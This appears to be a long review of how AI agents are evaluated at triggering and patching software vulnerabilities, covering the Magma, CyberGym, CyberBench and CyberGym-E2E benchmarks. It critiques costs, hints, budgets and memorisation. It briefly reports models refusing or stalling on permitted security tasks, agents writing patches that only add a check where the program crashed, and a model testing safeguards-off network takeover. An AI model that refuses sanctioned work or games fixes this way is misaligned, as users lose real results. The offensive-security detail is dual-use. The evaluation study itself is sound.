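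The team calls the two approaches complementary and recommends combining them. DIG, which has both an agent and a directed fuzzer, supports that advice. It triggered all 13 bugs that other tools had triggered in the first study but PBFuzz had missed. In the second study, it missed only one of the 52 bugs that AFL++ triggered. However, DIG's ablation included five of those 13 bugs, and its agent triggered three of them with the fuzzer switched off. A better agent could therefore avoid some of PBFuzz's failures without a fuzzer.

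In a simpler combination, an agent writes the seeds and an ordinary fuzzer does the rest. With seeds from *SeedSmith*, AFL++ was better than AFLGo at triggering chosen bugs, although AFL++ has no mechanism for targeting a specific bug.

### What each tool knew about the bug

The tools received different information, which strongly favours the agents. PBFuzz received each bug's location and trigger condition, and DIG received the patch and the public description. AFLGo and SelectFuzz received only a location, and AFL++ received nothing. In the picture viewer example, PBFuzz would be told that the caption must be longer than 16 bytes and would only have to write a valid file with such a caption, while AFL++ would have to produce one by chance.

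A fuzzer can't read a patch, so giving it the same information is hard. To convey it, Vadayath, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIJon*, had language models read the patches that reintroduce Magma's bugs and add annotations to the source code that make the fuzzer treat certain values as progress. In the picture viewer, an annotation could report the caption's length, so that the fuzzer would keep a file with a 12-letter caption as progress over one with a six-letter caption.

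The team tested this on 72 bugs that AFL++ had already reached, with ten 24-hour runs for each version. Plain AFL++ triggered 38 bugs and the annotated version 34. Annotations written by people did little better, with 37. They helped the fuzzer trigger some bugs sooner but delayed others, because it spent too much effort on annotated code. With the human annotations, it reached one libtiff bug about 4 million times before triggering it, and had reached it almost 64 million times by the end of the 24 hours.

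When Vadayath and colleagues annotated SQLite's bugs one at a time, the total rose from six to eight with the models' annotations and stayed at seven with human annotations. That test also used a separate 24-hour campaign for each of 15 bugs, so the extra computing time may explain the gain.

The information helped the agents partly because they could use it. Whether that advantage was unfair depends on the purpose of the test. A maintainer who wants to reproduce a known bug usually has a report or a patch, and a tool deserves credit for being able to read it. Unknown bugs have neither, so the results are poor evidence of how well the agents would find them. Zeng and colleagues did not run PBFuzz without the trigger conditions, so nobody knows how many of its 57 bugs depended on them.

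### Harnesses and seeds

PBFuzz triggered six bugs, five in PHP and one in OpenSSL, without using the harness that Magma supplies. For the PHP bugs, it found other entry points in PHP's own code, such as the command-line program. The fuzzers could use only Magma's harness, so the comparison favours the agent. Without those six bugs, PBFuzz's total is 51, two more than AFL++ with CmpLog triggered in the first study. In the second study, AFL++ triggered 51 bugs with CmpLog and 52 without it.

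Zeng and colleagues defend the switch as a real ability. They argue that newly written code often has no harness, and that earlier evaluators had not noticed that the supplied harnesses couldn't reach these bugs. This is a reasonable defence if the claim is about how useful PBFuzz is. But to compare search methods, the team should have run the fuzzers with the same harnesses, which it did not do.

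The OpenSSL result is more doubtful. PBFuzz wrote a harness that calls the faulty function directly and lets the input file set the function's arguments independently of the data supplied. Even correct code can fail when its caller passes inconsistent arguments, so a success through this harness is weak evidence that a real program could trigger the bug.

DIG's 80 bugs include three of the same five PHP bugs. Bao and colleagues do not mention changing the harness, so either DIG also used a different one or the claim that no tool could reach these bugs through Magma's harnesses is wrong. DIG would still have 77 bugs without these three, so its lead is hardly affected either way.

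A fuzzer's results also depend on its seeds, the files it starts from. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) gives every fuzzer the same default seeds so that differences in seeds can't affect the comparison. In both the PBFuzz and DIG comparisons, the conventional fuzzers started with Magma's seeds, which already reach 60 bugs. PBFuzz could look up those seeds too, but DIG wrote its files from scratch. The seeds therefore gave the fuzzers a head start over DIG on easy bugs, although DIG's model had learned the formats of PDF, PNG and SQL files during training.

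### The 25.6-fold speed-up

Zeng and colleagues report that PBFuzz was 25.6 times as efficient as AFL++ with CmpLog. They divided AFL++'s median time to trigger a bug, 8,680 seconds, by PBFuzz's, 339 seconds. But each median covers only the bugs that the tool triggered, 49 for AFL++ and 57 for PBFuzz. In the per-bug results, each tool's median is its time on a SQLite bug that the other tool never triggered.

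For the 38 bugs that both tools triggered, the median time to trigger was about 105 minutes for the fuzzer and about seven for PBFuzz, a ratio of about 16. PBFuzz was faster on 28 of these bugs. The fuzzer was faster on the other ten and triggered nine of them within three minutes.

The time limits distort the medians further. PBFuzz's runs ended after 30 minutes, so none of its successes could take longer. According to the listed times, the fuzzer would have triggered only 13 of its 49 bugs under the same limit, with a median of 2.4 minutes. It would then look more than twice as fast as PBFuzz, despite triggering fewer than a quarter as many bugs.

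Counting bugs at a fixed time avoids this problem. After half an hour, PBFuzz had triggered 57 bugs and the fuzzer about 13. The published totals of 57 and 49 understate PBFuzz's lead for someone who needs an answer about one bug that quickly, because the fuzzer's total comes from running 48 times as long.

Zeng and colleagues also say that they list each tool's fastest time, but the times for the fuzzers may be averages. They report that AFL++ needed about 20 hours for one libxml2 bug, which it triggered in six of ten runs. If 20 hours were the fastest time, all six successes would have come in the last four hours of the 24-hour runs. The figure looks more like an average that counts each failed run as 24 hours. If so, the list makes the fuzzers look slower than they were in their fastest runs.

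The 30-minute and 24-hour limits also cover different amounts of work. A fuzzer's 24 hours on SQLite cover all 20 bugs, while PBFuzz had up to 30 minutes for each bug, or up to ten hours in total. For the whole library, one fuzzer run had 2.4 times PBFuzz's maximum time, and ten runs had 24 times as much. The right measure depends on whether the user cares about a single bug or the whole library.

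### Preparation

PBFuzz's program-analysis tools need a map of the functions and paths in the target program, which conventional software prepares before the agent starts. Preparing the map took less than ten seconds per target for five of the libraries and 10 to 20 minutes for poppler and PHP. For OpenSSL, it sometimes did not finish, and took one to five hours when it did.

The reported times clearly leave out the preparation, since PBFuzz's listed time for several poppler bugs is about three minutes, less than the preparation alone takes. The omission favours the agent, but adding the preparation back would change the winner against CmpLog on only one of the 38 shared bugs, a PHP bug that took PBFuzz 15 minutes and CmpLog 18. On most of the others, CmpLog either won already or needed many hours.

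Preparation time would matter more to someone who wanted a quick answer about OpenSSL. PBFuzz triggered two OpenSSL bugs in four and eight minutes, but each could have taken hours if preparation is counted. AFL++ triggered both in under two minutes.

### Hours and dollars

Each tool had one processor core and 4 GB of memory on the team's own server, but PBFuzz also queried a model running on a company's remote computers. This gave the agent extra computing power, which a comparison of running times doesn't account for. Cost in money is a better common measure, though it depends on prices that change quickly.

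Zeng and colleagues report averages of $1.83 and 2.18 million tokens per vulnerability, but neither figure matches their breakdown by library. The simple average across the nine libraries is $2.04 and about 4.1 million tokens, and weighting the dollar costs by the number of bugs triggered gives $2.11.

The PBFuzz paper doesn't state whether its average cost of $1.83 includes failed attempts. Its count of tool calls apparently does, because 13,278 calls would be 233 for each of the 57 triggered bugs, and no library's average is above about 110 per bug. If the cost also includes failures, $1.83 is the average per attempt. The cost per triggered bug would then be $4.43 if the average is over all 138 bugs, or $8.93 if it is over the 278 bug-harness pairs. If the $1.83 covers only successes, the cost per triggered bug is still higher once failures are counted, by an unknown amount.

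The same confusion appears in the DIG paper by Bao and colleagues, which lists a cost of $3.03 "per PoC" with Sonnet 4.5. That figure is the total of $515.80 divided by all 170 attempts, of which 58% succeeded, so each success cost about $5.20. Gemini 3 Flash cost about $1 per success and DeepSeek 3.2 about 50 cents, although DeepSeek succeeded far less often.

Neither paper gives a cost for the fuzzers' computing time. As a rough illustration, if a processor core costs four cents an hour, ten 24-hour runs on SQLite, which has one harness, would cost $9.60. In the first study, AFL++ with CmpLog triggered seven SQLite bugs in ten runs, at about $1.40 per bug. PBFuzz also triggered seven, at an average of $2.45 per bug if failed attempts cost nothing, or $7 if each of the 20 attempts cost $2.45.

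On poppler, which has three harnesses, either PBFuzz or the fuzzer could be cheaper. Ten fuzzer runs on each harness would cost about $29, and the fuzzer triggered seven bugs. PBFuzz triggered 12, for between $12 and $69, depending on which attempts the average covers. PBFuzz was much faster on most bugs, but these figures don't show that it was cheaper.

### Ten runs against one

Pooling runs favours the fuzzers, just as it favoured the single prompt in the ablation. A bug that a tool has a 10% chance of triggering in each run has a 65% chance of counting in a total pooled over ten runs. For 12 of CmpLog's 49 bugs, the listed time is 20 hours or more. If those times are averages that include failed runs, most runs probably missed most of these 12 bugs, and a typical run would have triggered well under 49.

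PBFuzz would almost certainly have triggered more than 57 bugs in ten runs, but those runs would have cost about ten times as much. No choice of the number of runs is neutral, because it also sets each tool's budget.

In the repeat test on 23 bugs, PBFuzz triggered 18 every time, while AFL++ and its CmpLog version triggered some bugs in only one to three of their ten runs. Zeng and colleagues conclude that PBFuzz is more consistent.

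The choice of bugs helps PBFuzz, however. A bug qualified only if every tool in the test had triggered it at least once. The fuzzers had ten chances to trigger each bug and PBFuzz had one, at least on any given harness. So a bug that PBFuzz triggers 10% of the time would usually have been left out, while one that a fuzzer triggers 10% of the time would often have been kept. The sample is likely to contain bugs that PBFuzz triggers reliably and some that the fuzzers trigger only occasionally. The test still shows that PBFuzz triggers these bugs consistently, which matters to someone who can do only one run.

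DIG's repeat test has a similar weakness. It covered 18 bugs, which Bao and colleagues describe as a random selection of two per library. DIG had already triggered all 18 in the main experiment, where it triggered only 58% of Magma's bugs. A random draw from the whole benchmark would almost never contain only bugs that DIG had triggered, so the team must have drawn from its successes. The 96% success rate in the repeat test therefore shows that DIG can usually repeat a success, but not how often another run would trigger one of the 58 bugs it missed.

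### Results copied between papers

Bao and colleagues compare DIG's 24-hour run with PBFuzz's 30-minute run, which favours DIG. After half an hour each, DIG still led clearly, 68 to 57, but by about half the published margin.

The copied results cause more problems in the paper's speed figures. The headline figure is a maximum speed-up of 3,664 times, for a libxml2 bug that DIG triggered in half a minute. It compares DIG with the average time of the 12 other tools, which counts every failure as 24 hours and includes one week for LLAMAFUZZ, which uses a language model to vary inputs. The LLAMAFUZZ entry makes up almost half of the 12 tools' combined time. Cursor triggered the same bug in 1.6 minutes, so DIG was about three times as fast as the best alternative. Of the 84 bugs that at least one tool triggered, DIG was faster than the average of the other tools on 78 but faster than the best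 of them on 44.

These averages are also unfair to PBFuzz and Cursor. If PBFuzz gave up after 30 minutes, the calculation treats it as having searched for 24 hours. The table of totals favors LLAMAFUZZ. Bao and colleagues copied its 46 bugs from the tool's original paper, and 12 of them took two days or a week. Within the 24 hours the other fuzzers had, its total would be 34. The copied results also date from 2024, before Sonnet 4.5 was released, although the DIG paper states that all the tools based on language models used Sonnet 4.5.

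The same tool can give different results in different laboratories, even when both teams ran it themselves. In the first study, all the AFL-based fuzzers triggered one of two PHP bugs within half a minute and none triggered the other. In the second study, the results were reversed. Mixed-up labels or a corrected canary could explain this, but the paper doesn't mention either. The reversal doesn't change the totals, but any list of bugs that only one tool triggered may be wrong.

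AFL++ triggered 47 bugs in one study and 52 in the other. The second team had a newer server, which may account for some of the difference. Vadayath and colleagues triggered 38 with AFL++, partly because it made no progress on libsndfile, where it triggered seven bugs in each of the other studies. Without libsndfile, the three totals are 40, 45 and 38, so plain AFL++ can differ by about seven bugs from one laboratory to the next. PBFuzz's lead over the best fuzzer, which was eight bugs in its own study and two without the harness changes, is about that size or smaller. DIG's lead of 28 is much too large to be explained by variation between laboratories.

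### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A fair comparison would use the same version of Magma, builds and harnesses for every tool. If an agent found a better harness, the evaluators would rerun the fuzzers with it. The PBFuzz and DIG evaluations both used the older version of Magma, which has 138 bugs. Testing both tools on the update by Hazimeh and colleagues would show whether they keep their lead on newer code.

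The evaluators would also test each agent first with only the library, then with the bug's location, and then with the patch or trigger condition. Directed fuzzers would receive the same location. The results would show how much of the agents' lead comes from the hints and how much from the search.

Every tool would run several times on the same machine with the same time limit. The evaluators would publish the number of bugs triggered over time, both for single runs and for all runs combined, and treat unfinished runs as censored. They would also plot these results against cost in dollars, including preparation and failed attempts. Running an agent ten times on every bug would be expensive, but a random sample of the 138 bugs, drawn before any tool had run, would cost less and avoid the bias in both repeat tests.

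Some differences would remain. Models learn about file formats, and perhaps about Magma's bugs, during training, and evaluators can't remove that knowledge. There is also no agreed way to assign each bug a share of the model's training cost. The annotation experiment showed that fuzzers can't make full use of a written description. AFL++ also searches for every bug in a library at once, including unknown ones, which is what a project needs when it tests its code every night. PBFuzz and DIG work on one named bug at a time, which is what a developer needs after receiving a patch.

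## CyberGym and other benchmarks built from OSS-Fuzz bugs

Magma's 138 bugs are too few to separate models with similar scores. If we treat the bugs as a random sample, the score of a model that triggers half of them has a standard error of about four percentage points. With 1,507 bugs, the standard error falls to 1.3 points. Magma is also slow to extend, because a person has to port each bug and write its canary.

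Wang and colleagues built CyberGym, the benchmark with 1,507 bugs, from the records of OSS-Fuzz. This Google service has fuzzed open-source software continuously since 2016 and has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects. For each one, it stores an input that triggers the bug, reports the bug to the developers and keeps checking whether the input still triggers it. Software can therefore assemble most of a benchmark task from these records. Earlier benchmarks built from real projects had at most 200 tasks.

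The CyberGym bugs come from 188 projects and became public between January 2017 and April 2025. The median task has about 387,000 lines of code. Six of Magma's nine libraries are included but account for only 90 tasks. To build a task, the team searched the code changes from the day OSS-Fuzz's input stopped triggering the bug and found the one that fixed it. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the developers' note on that change as a description of the bug, typically about 24 words long. The team checked 150 of these descriptions by hand and found that six lacked the information needed to locate the bug.

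Every CyberGym bug has a known triggering input, so a perfect tool should score close to 100%, whereas nobody knows how many of Magma's bugs can be triggered. But CyberGym is limited to bugs that a fuzzer has already found and a sanitizer can detect, almost all of them memory errors in C and C++.

### Two builds instead of a canary

CyberGym tests each input, with sanitizers on, against two builds of the program, one from just before the bug was fixed and one from just after. The input passes if it crashes only the earlier build. In the picture viewer, a file with a 200-byte caption would crash the old version but not the fixed one. CyberGym doesn't use canaries, so the source code has no written trigger condition for an agent to read.

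But this check identifies the bug only indirectly. Suppose the fixed viewer rejects a file as soon as it reads a caption length above 16, before it loads the colours. A file with a long caption and a faulty colour table might crash the old version while it loads the colours, and the new version would reject the file. The file would pass the check although the caption never overflowed, whereas a canary beside the copying line would have recorded nothing.

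The check can also reject an input that triggers the right bug if the developers' fix was incomplete and the fixed build still crashes. In Wang and colleagues' tests, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed a fixed build. The team traced some of these crashes to 18 incomplete fixes and, for those tasks, replaced the fixed build with a later, fully repaired one. An earlier version of their paper counted crashes of the fixed build as a separate kind of success.

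During an attempt, the agent can run only the old build, so it learns whether an input caused a crash but not whether the crash came from the target bug. Wang and colleagues tell general coding agents to stop at the first crash, so triggering a different bug ends the attempt and usually counts as a failure.

### Results in 2025

CyberGym can supply four levels of information. The table shows how GPT-4.1 did at each level in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with up to 100 steps per task.

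| Level | What the agent receives | Bugs triggered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The code before the fix | 3.5% |
| 1 | Also the description of the bug | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also the chain of function calls at the crash | 13.1% |
| 3 | Also the fix and the repaired code | 17.1% |

Published scores normally use level 1. The Magma agents' tasks were closer to level 3, because PBFuzz received the trigger condition and DIG received the patch.

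In the first version of the paper, the best model at level 1 was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 11.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 later reached 17.9%. To save money, the team tested the effect of reasoning on a random subset of 300 tasks. GPT-5 rose from 7.7% with minimal reasoning to 22.0% with high reasoning, while three other models gained between 1.6 and 3 points. GPT-5's lead over Sonnet 4 with reasoning was eight tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

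Some low scores had little to do with how well the model understood code. OpenAI's o4-mini scored only 2.5%, partly because it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation. Models did much better on bugs that a short input could trigger. Sonnet 4 triggered 55% of the bugs whose known triggering input was under ten bytes, but only about 10% to 15% of those whose input was over 100 bytes.

GPT-4.1's score varied little across four scaffolds, from 7.2% to 9.4%, at an average cost of about $2 per task. However, the scaffolds succeeded on different tasks, and at least one scaffold triggered the bug in 18.4% of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the scaffolds have complementary strengths. Some of the increase may be luck, because four attempts in one scaffold would also trigger more bugs than one attempt.

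Later tests found larger effects. When Shi and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the harder task of finding bugs without a description, it produced a crash in 18.1% of tasks in Claude Code and 9.3% in OpenHands. OpenHands tended to read whole files, which used up the model's context, while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* reports that DeepSeek 3.2, a cheap open model, triggered 64.6% of 203 CyberGym bugs in a specialised scaffold, well ahead of GPT-5 in a general one. The specialised scaffold was given the bug's location in the code, while GPT-5 was given the description and the chain of function calls, so the set-ups differed in information as well as tools.

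### From 18% to 84%

AI companies adopted CyberGym for their system cards, the documents where they report tests of a new model. The table combines Wang and colleagues' results with scores Anthropic has published for its own models.

| Model | Bugs triggered | Tasks | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 1,507 | OpenHands, up to 100 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | 1,507 | OpenHands, up to 100 steps |
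| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.0% | 300 | OpenHands, up to 100 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 1,507 | Anthropic, one attempt per task |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 1,507 | Anthropic, one attempt per task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 1,507 | Anthropic, one attempt per task |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 1,507 | Anthropic, one attempt per task |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 1,507 | Anthropic, one attempt per task |

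The last three scores come from the mid-2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, for which Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. The card's section on CyberGym gives neither the scaffold nor the token budget. The rise from 18% to 84% is far too large to be chance, but these figures don't show how much of it came from better models and how much from better scaffolds or longer runs. The scores in the top three rows can be ranked only very roughly against those below them.

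By the time Mythos 5 was tested, the benchmark had almost stopped separating the strongest models. Mythos 5 scored 0.7 points higher than Mythos Preview, a difference of about ten tasks that could be due to chance. It crashed the target program in 99.4% of tasks, all but about nine, but in about 235 tasks the crash did not count. Some of these failures may be due to the model, for example if it stopped after triggering a different bug, while others may be due to vague bug descriptions or the check that decides whether a crash counts. The bugs in the 16% of tasks that Mythos 5 failed are therefore not necessarily too hard for it to trigger.

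Anthropic then dropped CyberGym. It is not among the five cyber evaluations in the system card for Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it had retired the benchmark "due to saturation". Both cards include *ExploitGym*, which tests exploitation instead.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) and Google's Gemini 4 comparisons also omit CyberGym. Of the four cyber tests listed in *GPT‑5.6*, the closest to CyberGym is SEC-Bench Pro, in which models also have to produce inputs that trigger vulnerabilities in complex software. GPT-5.5 scored 45.8% on that test and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.2%. A later comparison by Google DeepMind gives 90.5% for Gemini 4 Neon and 88.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, so scores on SEC-Bench Pro are approaching the maximum too.

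Google used CyberGym to test a smaller, specialised model. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) compares it with other companies' models, using figures from those companies' own tests. Google ran its model inside CodeMender, its code-security agent, which could call the model up to five times per task. The comparison is therefore between whole systems with different scaffolds and budgets. The post describes CyberGym as having "hundreds" of vulnerabilities and does not specify whether Google ran all 1,507.

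A saturated test can make two unequal models look the same. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to the maximum, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has repeatedly had to replace its tests, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes building progressively harder ones since 2023.

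### Taking away the description

The task is harder without a description of the vulnerability, as in CyberGym's level 0, because the agent must find a bug before it can trigger one. This is closer to how fuzzers and people look for unknown flaws.

Anthropic has an internal test of this kind, also called OSS-Fuzz. It uses about 830 harnesses from 228 projects and gives the model no clues about the bug. Anthropic's Mythos 5 card reports that the model caused a memory-safety crash or something more serious on 80.0% of targets, compared with 76.7% for Mythos Preview and 61.5% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 later scored 79.4% and Mythos 5.1 scored 78.7%. Three successive models, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, are within 1.3 points of each other on finding and triggering bugs, although the same cards show much larger differences in how well they exploit them.

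*CyberBench* (2026) is a public test without bug descriptions, run by an outside evaluator, Vals AI. In 60 tasks, the agent receives the source code, the compiled program and some basic data about the task, and must produce an input that triggers the bug. The bugs are newer than CyberGym's. The input must crash the build from before the fix and, where the comparison is valid, must not crash the build from after it. In another 56 tasks, the agent receives the triggering input and must write a patch. All models use the same simple scaffold, mini-swe-agent.

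On 5 November 2026, a model called Wonder ranked first at 80.4%, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 78.0% and Gemini 4 Argon at 77.9%. These overall scores combine triggering and patching, so they can't be compared with CyberGym's. The benchmark has only 116 tasks, so a score near 78% has a standard error of almost four points. The top 20 models are within about eight points of each other, and much of their order could be chance. Costs differ far more than scores. Wonder cost $3.66 per test, while MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.4% at five cents per test.

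Some models refuse these tasks, and Vals AI counts each refusal as a failure, so its ranking is a poor guide to what the models can do. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% in its ordinary version and 74.6% in one marked CVP, presumably for the Cyber Verification Program, through which Anthropic gives approved users wider access. GPT-6 Astra scored only 41.1% and spent about four minutes per test, although AISI found that the same model, with safeguards off, could take over the institute's hardest simulated network. Refusals are the most likely explanation for Astra's low score.

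### From discovery to repair

CyberGym-E2E, by Shi and colleagues, also withholds the description, and it asks the agent to repair the bug. It began with 615 tasks and now has 920, from 139 projects. The agent works in a full build environment, where it can change and recompile the program. It has to cause a crash, write a patch that stops that crash, and keep the developers' own tests passing. The evaluators then run OSS-Fuzz's original input on the patched program to check whether the agent found and fixed the known bug or a different one.

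The table shows results for newer models. Each task had limits of $10 and 90 minutes, except in the last row, which had no cost limit.

| Model and scaffold | Caused a crash | Crash fixed, tests passed | Known bug also fixed | Patch alone, with crash supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% | 83.0% |
| Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% | 84.1% |
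| Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% | 85.8% |

Finding and triggering a bug is the hard part for these agents. Once they caused a crash, they nearly always produced a patch that passed. Shi and colleagues warn that a few of those patches only add a check where the program crashed, without fixing the underlying mistake.

The crash rate in this test is also a more lenient measure than CyberGym's success rate in one respect, because a crash from any bug counts. GPT-5.4 succeeded overall in 65.9% of tasks, but its patch stopped the original input in only 22.2%. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who needs to reproduce one reported vulnerability, while a maintainer who wants fewer bugs would also benefit from finding a different real bug.

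### How the score depends on the budget

Opus 4.6's score rose from 37.9% to 62.6% when Shi and colleagues removed the cost limit. At $10 per task it was far behind GPT-5.4, but without the limit it almost matched GPT-5.4's capped score. Opus cost much more per token, so it could do less work within the $10 limit. The capped comparison is a fair measure of what a user gets for $10, but it would have badly misled a security evaluator who wants to know what the model can do.

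The team measured the effect in more detail with earlier models. The table gives the share of the original 615 tasks in which the agent found, triggered and patched a bug.

| Cost limit per task | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.4% | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| $2 | 2.0% | 8.1% | 11.9% |
| $5 | 11.0% | 14.5% | 17.4% |
| $10 | 19.2% | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| None | 34.1% | not tested | not tested |

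Opus 4.5 looks almost incapable with a budget of $2 per task. More than half of its runs were still going when they reached the $10 limit. These runs are censored, so they can't be used to tell whether the model would have succeeded with a larger budget.

Opus 4.5 did not show the diminishing returns from extra time that Shi and colleagues describe, though the other models did. Without a cost limit, it succeeded in 13.9% of tasks after 30 minutes, 23.2% after an hour and 34.1% after 90 minutes. It gained slightly more in the last half-hour than in the one before, and its score would probably have kept rising past the time limit. Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, gained only 0.2 points when its budget doubled from $5 to $10. Distinguishing these two patterns takes two or three scores at increasing budgets.

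The original CyberGym paper limited agents to 100 steps. Most of Sonnet 4's successes came between steps 20 and 80, and nearly half of its runs failed near the limit. Wang and colleagues concluded that 100 steps was a good compromise. That may have been true for Sonnet 4, but there is no reason to expect a model that can work usefully for much longer to level off at the same point.

Longer runs also help with later stages of an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on *ExploitGym* rose from 24.9% with a two-hour limit to 33.7% with six hours. OpenAI's summary table lists the six-hour score beside GPT-5.5's 15.1%, but the text compares that 15.1% with the two-hour score. In comments printed in the Mythos 5 card, AISI wrote that higher token limits would probably improve performance in its network simulations. None of these results measures how CyberGym scores grow with the number of tokens, so that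 relationship remains unknown for current models.

### One attempt or several

Evaluators can also spend a larger budget on several separate attempts. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. If the chance of success on task i is pᵢ and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = the average over all tasks of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

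This is the same reasoning as in Böhme and Falk's formula for the number of bugs a fuzzer finds.

Suppose two models each attempt ten tasks. Model A always solves five and never solves the other five. Model B always solves four, has a one-in-four chance on each of another four, and never solves the last two. Both have an expected pass@1 of 50%, since B solves 4 + 4 × 0.25 = 5 tasks on average. With five attempts per task, A still solves 50%. B's chance on each of those four uncertain tasks rises to 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76%, so it solves about 4 + 4 × 0.76 = 7 tasks on average, or 70%.

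Pass@1 alone therefore can't predict pass@5. Applying the formula to the average of 50%, as if every task were equally hard, would give 97% for both models, which is far too high. Comparing one company's pass@1 with another's pass@5 would be just as wrong.

Shi and colleagues' results are closer to model A. They write that tasks an agent failed once "overwhelmingly fail again" on a second attempt without guidance, because the agent tends to repeat its mistakes. This makes it more likely that the feedback itself produced the gain of five to seven points in their feedback experiment. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.2% on SEC-Bench Pro as a single agent and 74.3% in a mode that by default runs four agents in parallel. Those agents coordinate, so the second figure is not a true pass@4.

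Extra attempts are useful in practice only if someone can pick out the successful one. A crash is easy to see, but CyberGym's check also needs the fixed version of the program, which doesn't exist while a bug is still open. About one in six of Mythos 5's crashes were not valid reproductions of the target bug. A user with five crashing inputs would have to compare each crash report with the bug's description, and might choose the wrong one. Pass@5 is therefore an upper limit on the user's success rate, reached only if they always choose correctly.

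Google's result for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber falls between the two measures. CodeMender calls the model up to five times and combines the work into one final report, and only that report is scored. Popa and Flynn label the score pass@1, which is accurate for the number of answers submitted but may understate the number of model calls by a factor of five.

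## Why a score can be too high

A test can overstate a model's ability if the model remembers the bug from training, triggers a different bug that the check accepts, receives much of the answer in its prompt, or finds the answer during the test. Single prompts, small budgets and low step limits have the opposite effect and can make a model look weaker than it is.

### Bugs the model may remember

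When a benchmark uses fixed vulnerabilities, the bug report, the patch and often a triggering input are online, where AI companies collect training data. A model that has memorised the triggering input can pass without analysing the program. Neither a canary nor a comparison of two builds can detect this, because the copied input does trigger the bug.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs that models remembered the bugs in CyberGym. They compared each model's results on bugs that became public before and after its training cut-off, the date its training data ends.

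| Model | Triggered, bugs from before the cut-off | Triggered, bugs from after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. These models did not rely on memory alone, since they also triggered bugs they could not have seen. But the groups of newer bugs are too small to rule out a moderate effect from memory. With 11 successes in 88 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true rate on new bugs could be from about 7% to 21%. If it were 7%, memory might explain two-fifths of the model's successes on the older bugs. The comparison also assumes that old and new bugs are equally hard to trigger.

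Wang and colleagues also take the low scores as a sign that memory is little help. That argument no longer holds, because scores are now above 80%. Nobody can repeat the comparison for models trained on data from after April 2025, when the last CyberGym bug became public, and these probably include all the models with the highest scores. The problem is worse for Magma. Version 1.2 dates from 2021, so every bug in it is older than the training cut-off of every agent's model in the Magma comparisons.

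Some later evidence points against a large effect. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, ran GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on all 1,507 tasks. It passed 92.1% of the 139 tasks that Wang's team had added to cover more recent bugs, and 84.6% of the rest. A model that relied mainly on memory would probably do better on bugs that had been public for longer. However, GLM-5.3 may have trained on both groups, and the newer tasks may be easier or contain fewer errors.

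Evaluators usually try to avoid leaked answers by testing models on bugs newer than their training data. *SWE-Test* argues that this only delays the problem, because the next model's training data will include those bugs. It cites an analysis of InterCode-CTF, an older set of hacking puzzles, that found a leaked-solution rate of about 14% for one leading model. The branch-finding tasks in *SWE-Test* have no public answers, but making a program take a branch doesn't necessarily trigger a vulnerability.

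Recent bugs are also scarce. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) had 16 combinations of agent, model and task in which the bug was newer than the model's cut-off, but these covered only three CVEs, so a success rate based on them would count the same bugs repeatedly. According to the paper, withholding a sample input from the prompt also doesn't remove what a model already knows about the bug.

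*JavaVulBench* (2026), a test of whether models can recognise vulnerable Java code, asks its users to report two scores, one for all the bugs and one for those published after the model's cut-off. Other benchmarks could easily do the same. However, the cut-off is only a rough guide to whether a particular bug was in the training data, which outsiders can't inspect, as *PentestEval* (2025) points out.

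A more direct test is to give the model only the task's name. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) gave three models only the file names from a public set of test programs and asked which programs were vulnerable. The models were right between 49.8% and 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. This shows that they had not memorised the labels by file name, but they might still have recalled them on seeing the code. On Magma, an evaluator could give a model only the CVE number of each bug and ask it to describe the bug. This would at least identify the tasks where success is hard to interpret because the model can already describe the fault and the fix.

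### Successes that miss the intended bug

*PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an apparent success was false. The researchers gave coding agents 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects. For each one, the agent had to write a small program that used the project's code, triggered the vulnerability, checked for an effect such as a newly created file, and printed a success message. The researchers then compared the executed lines of code with the vulnerability's known location.

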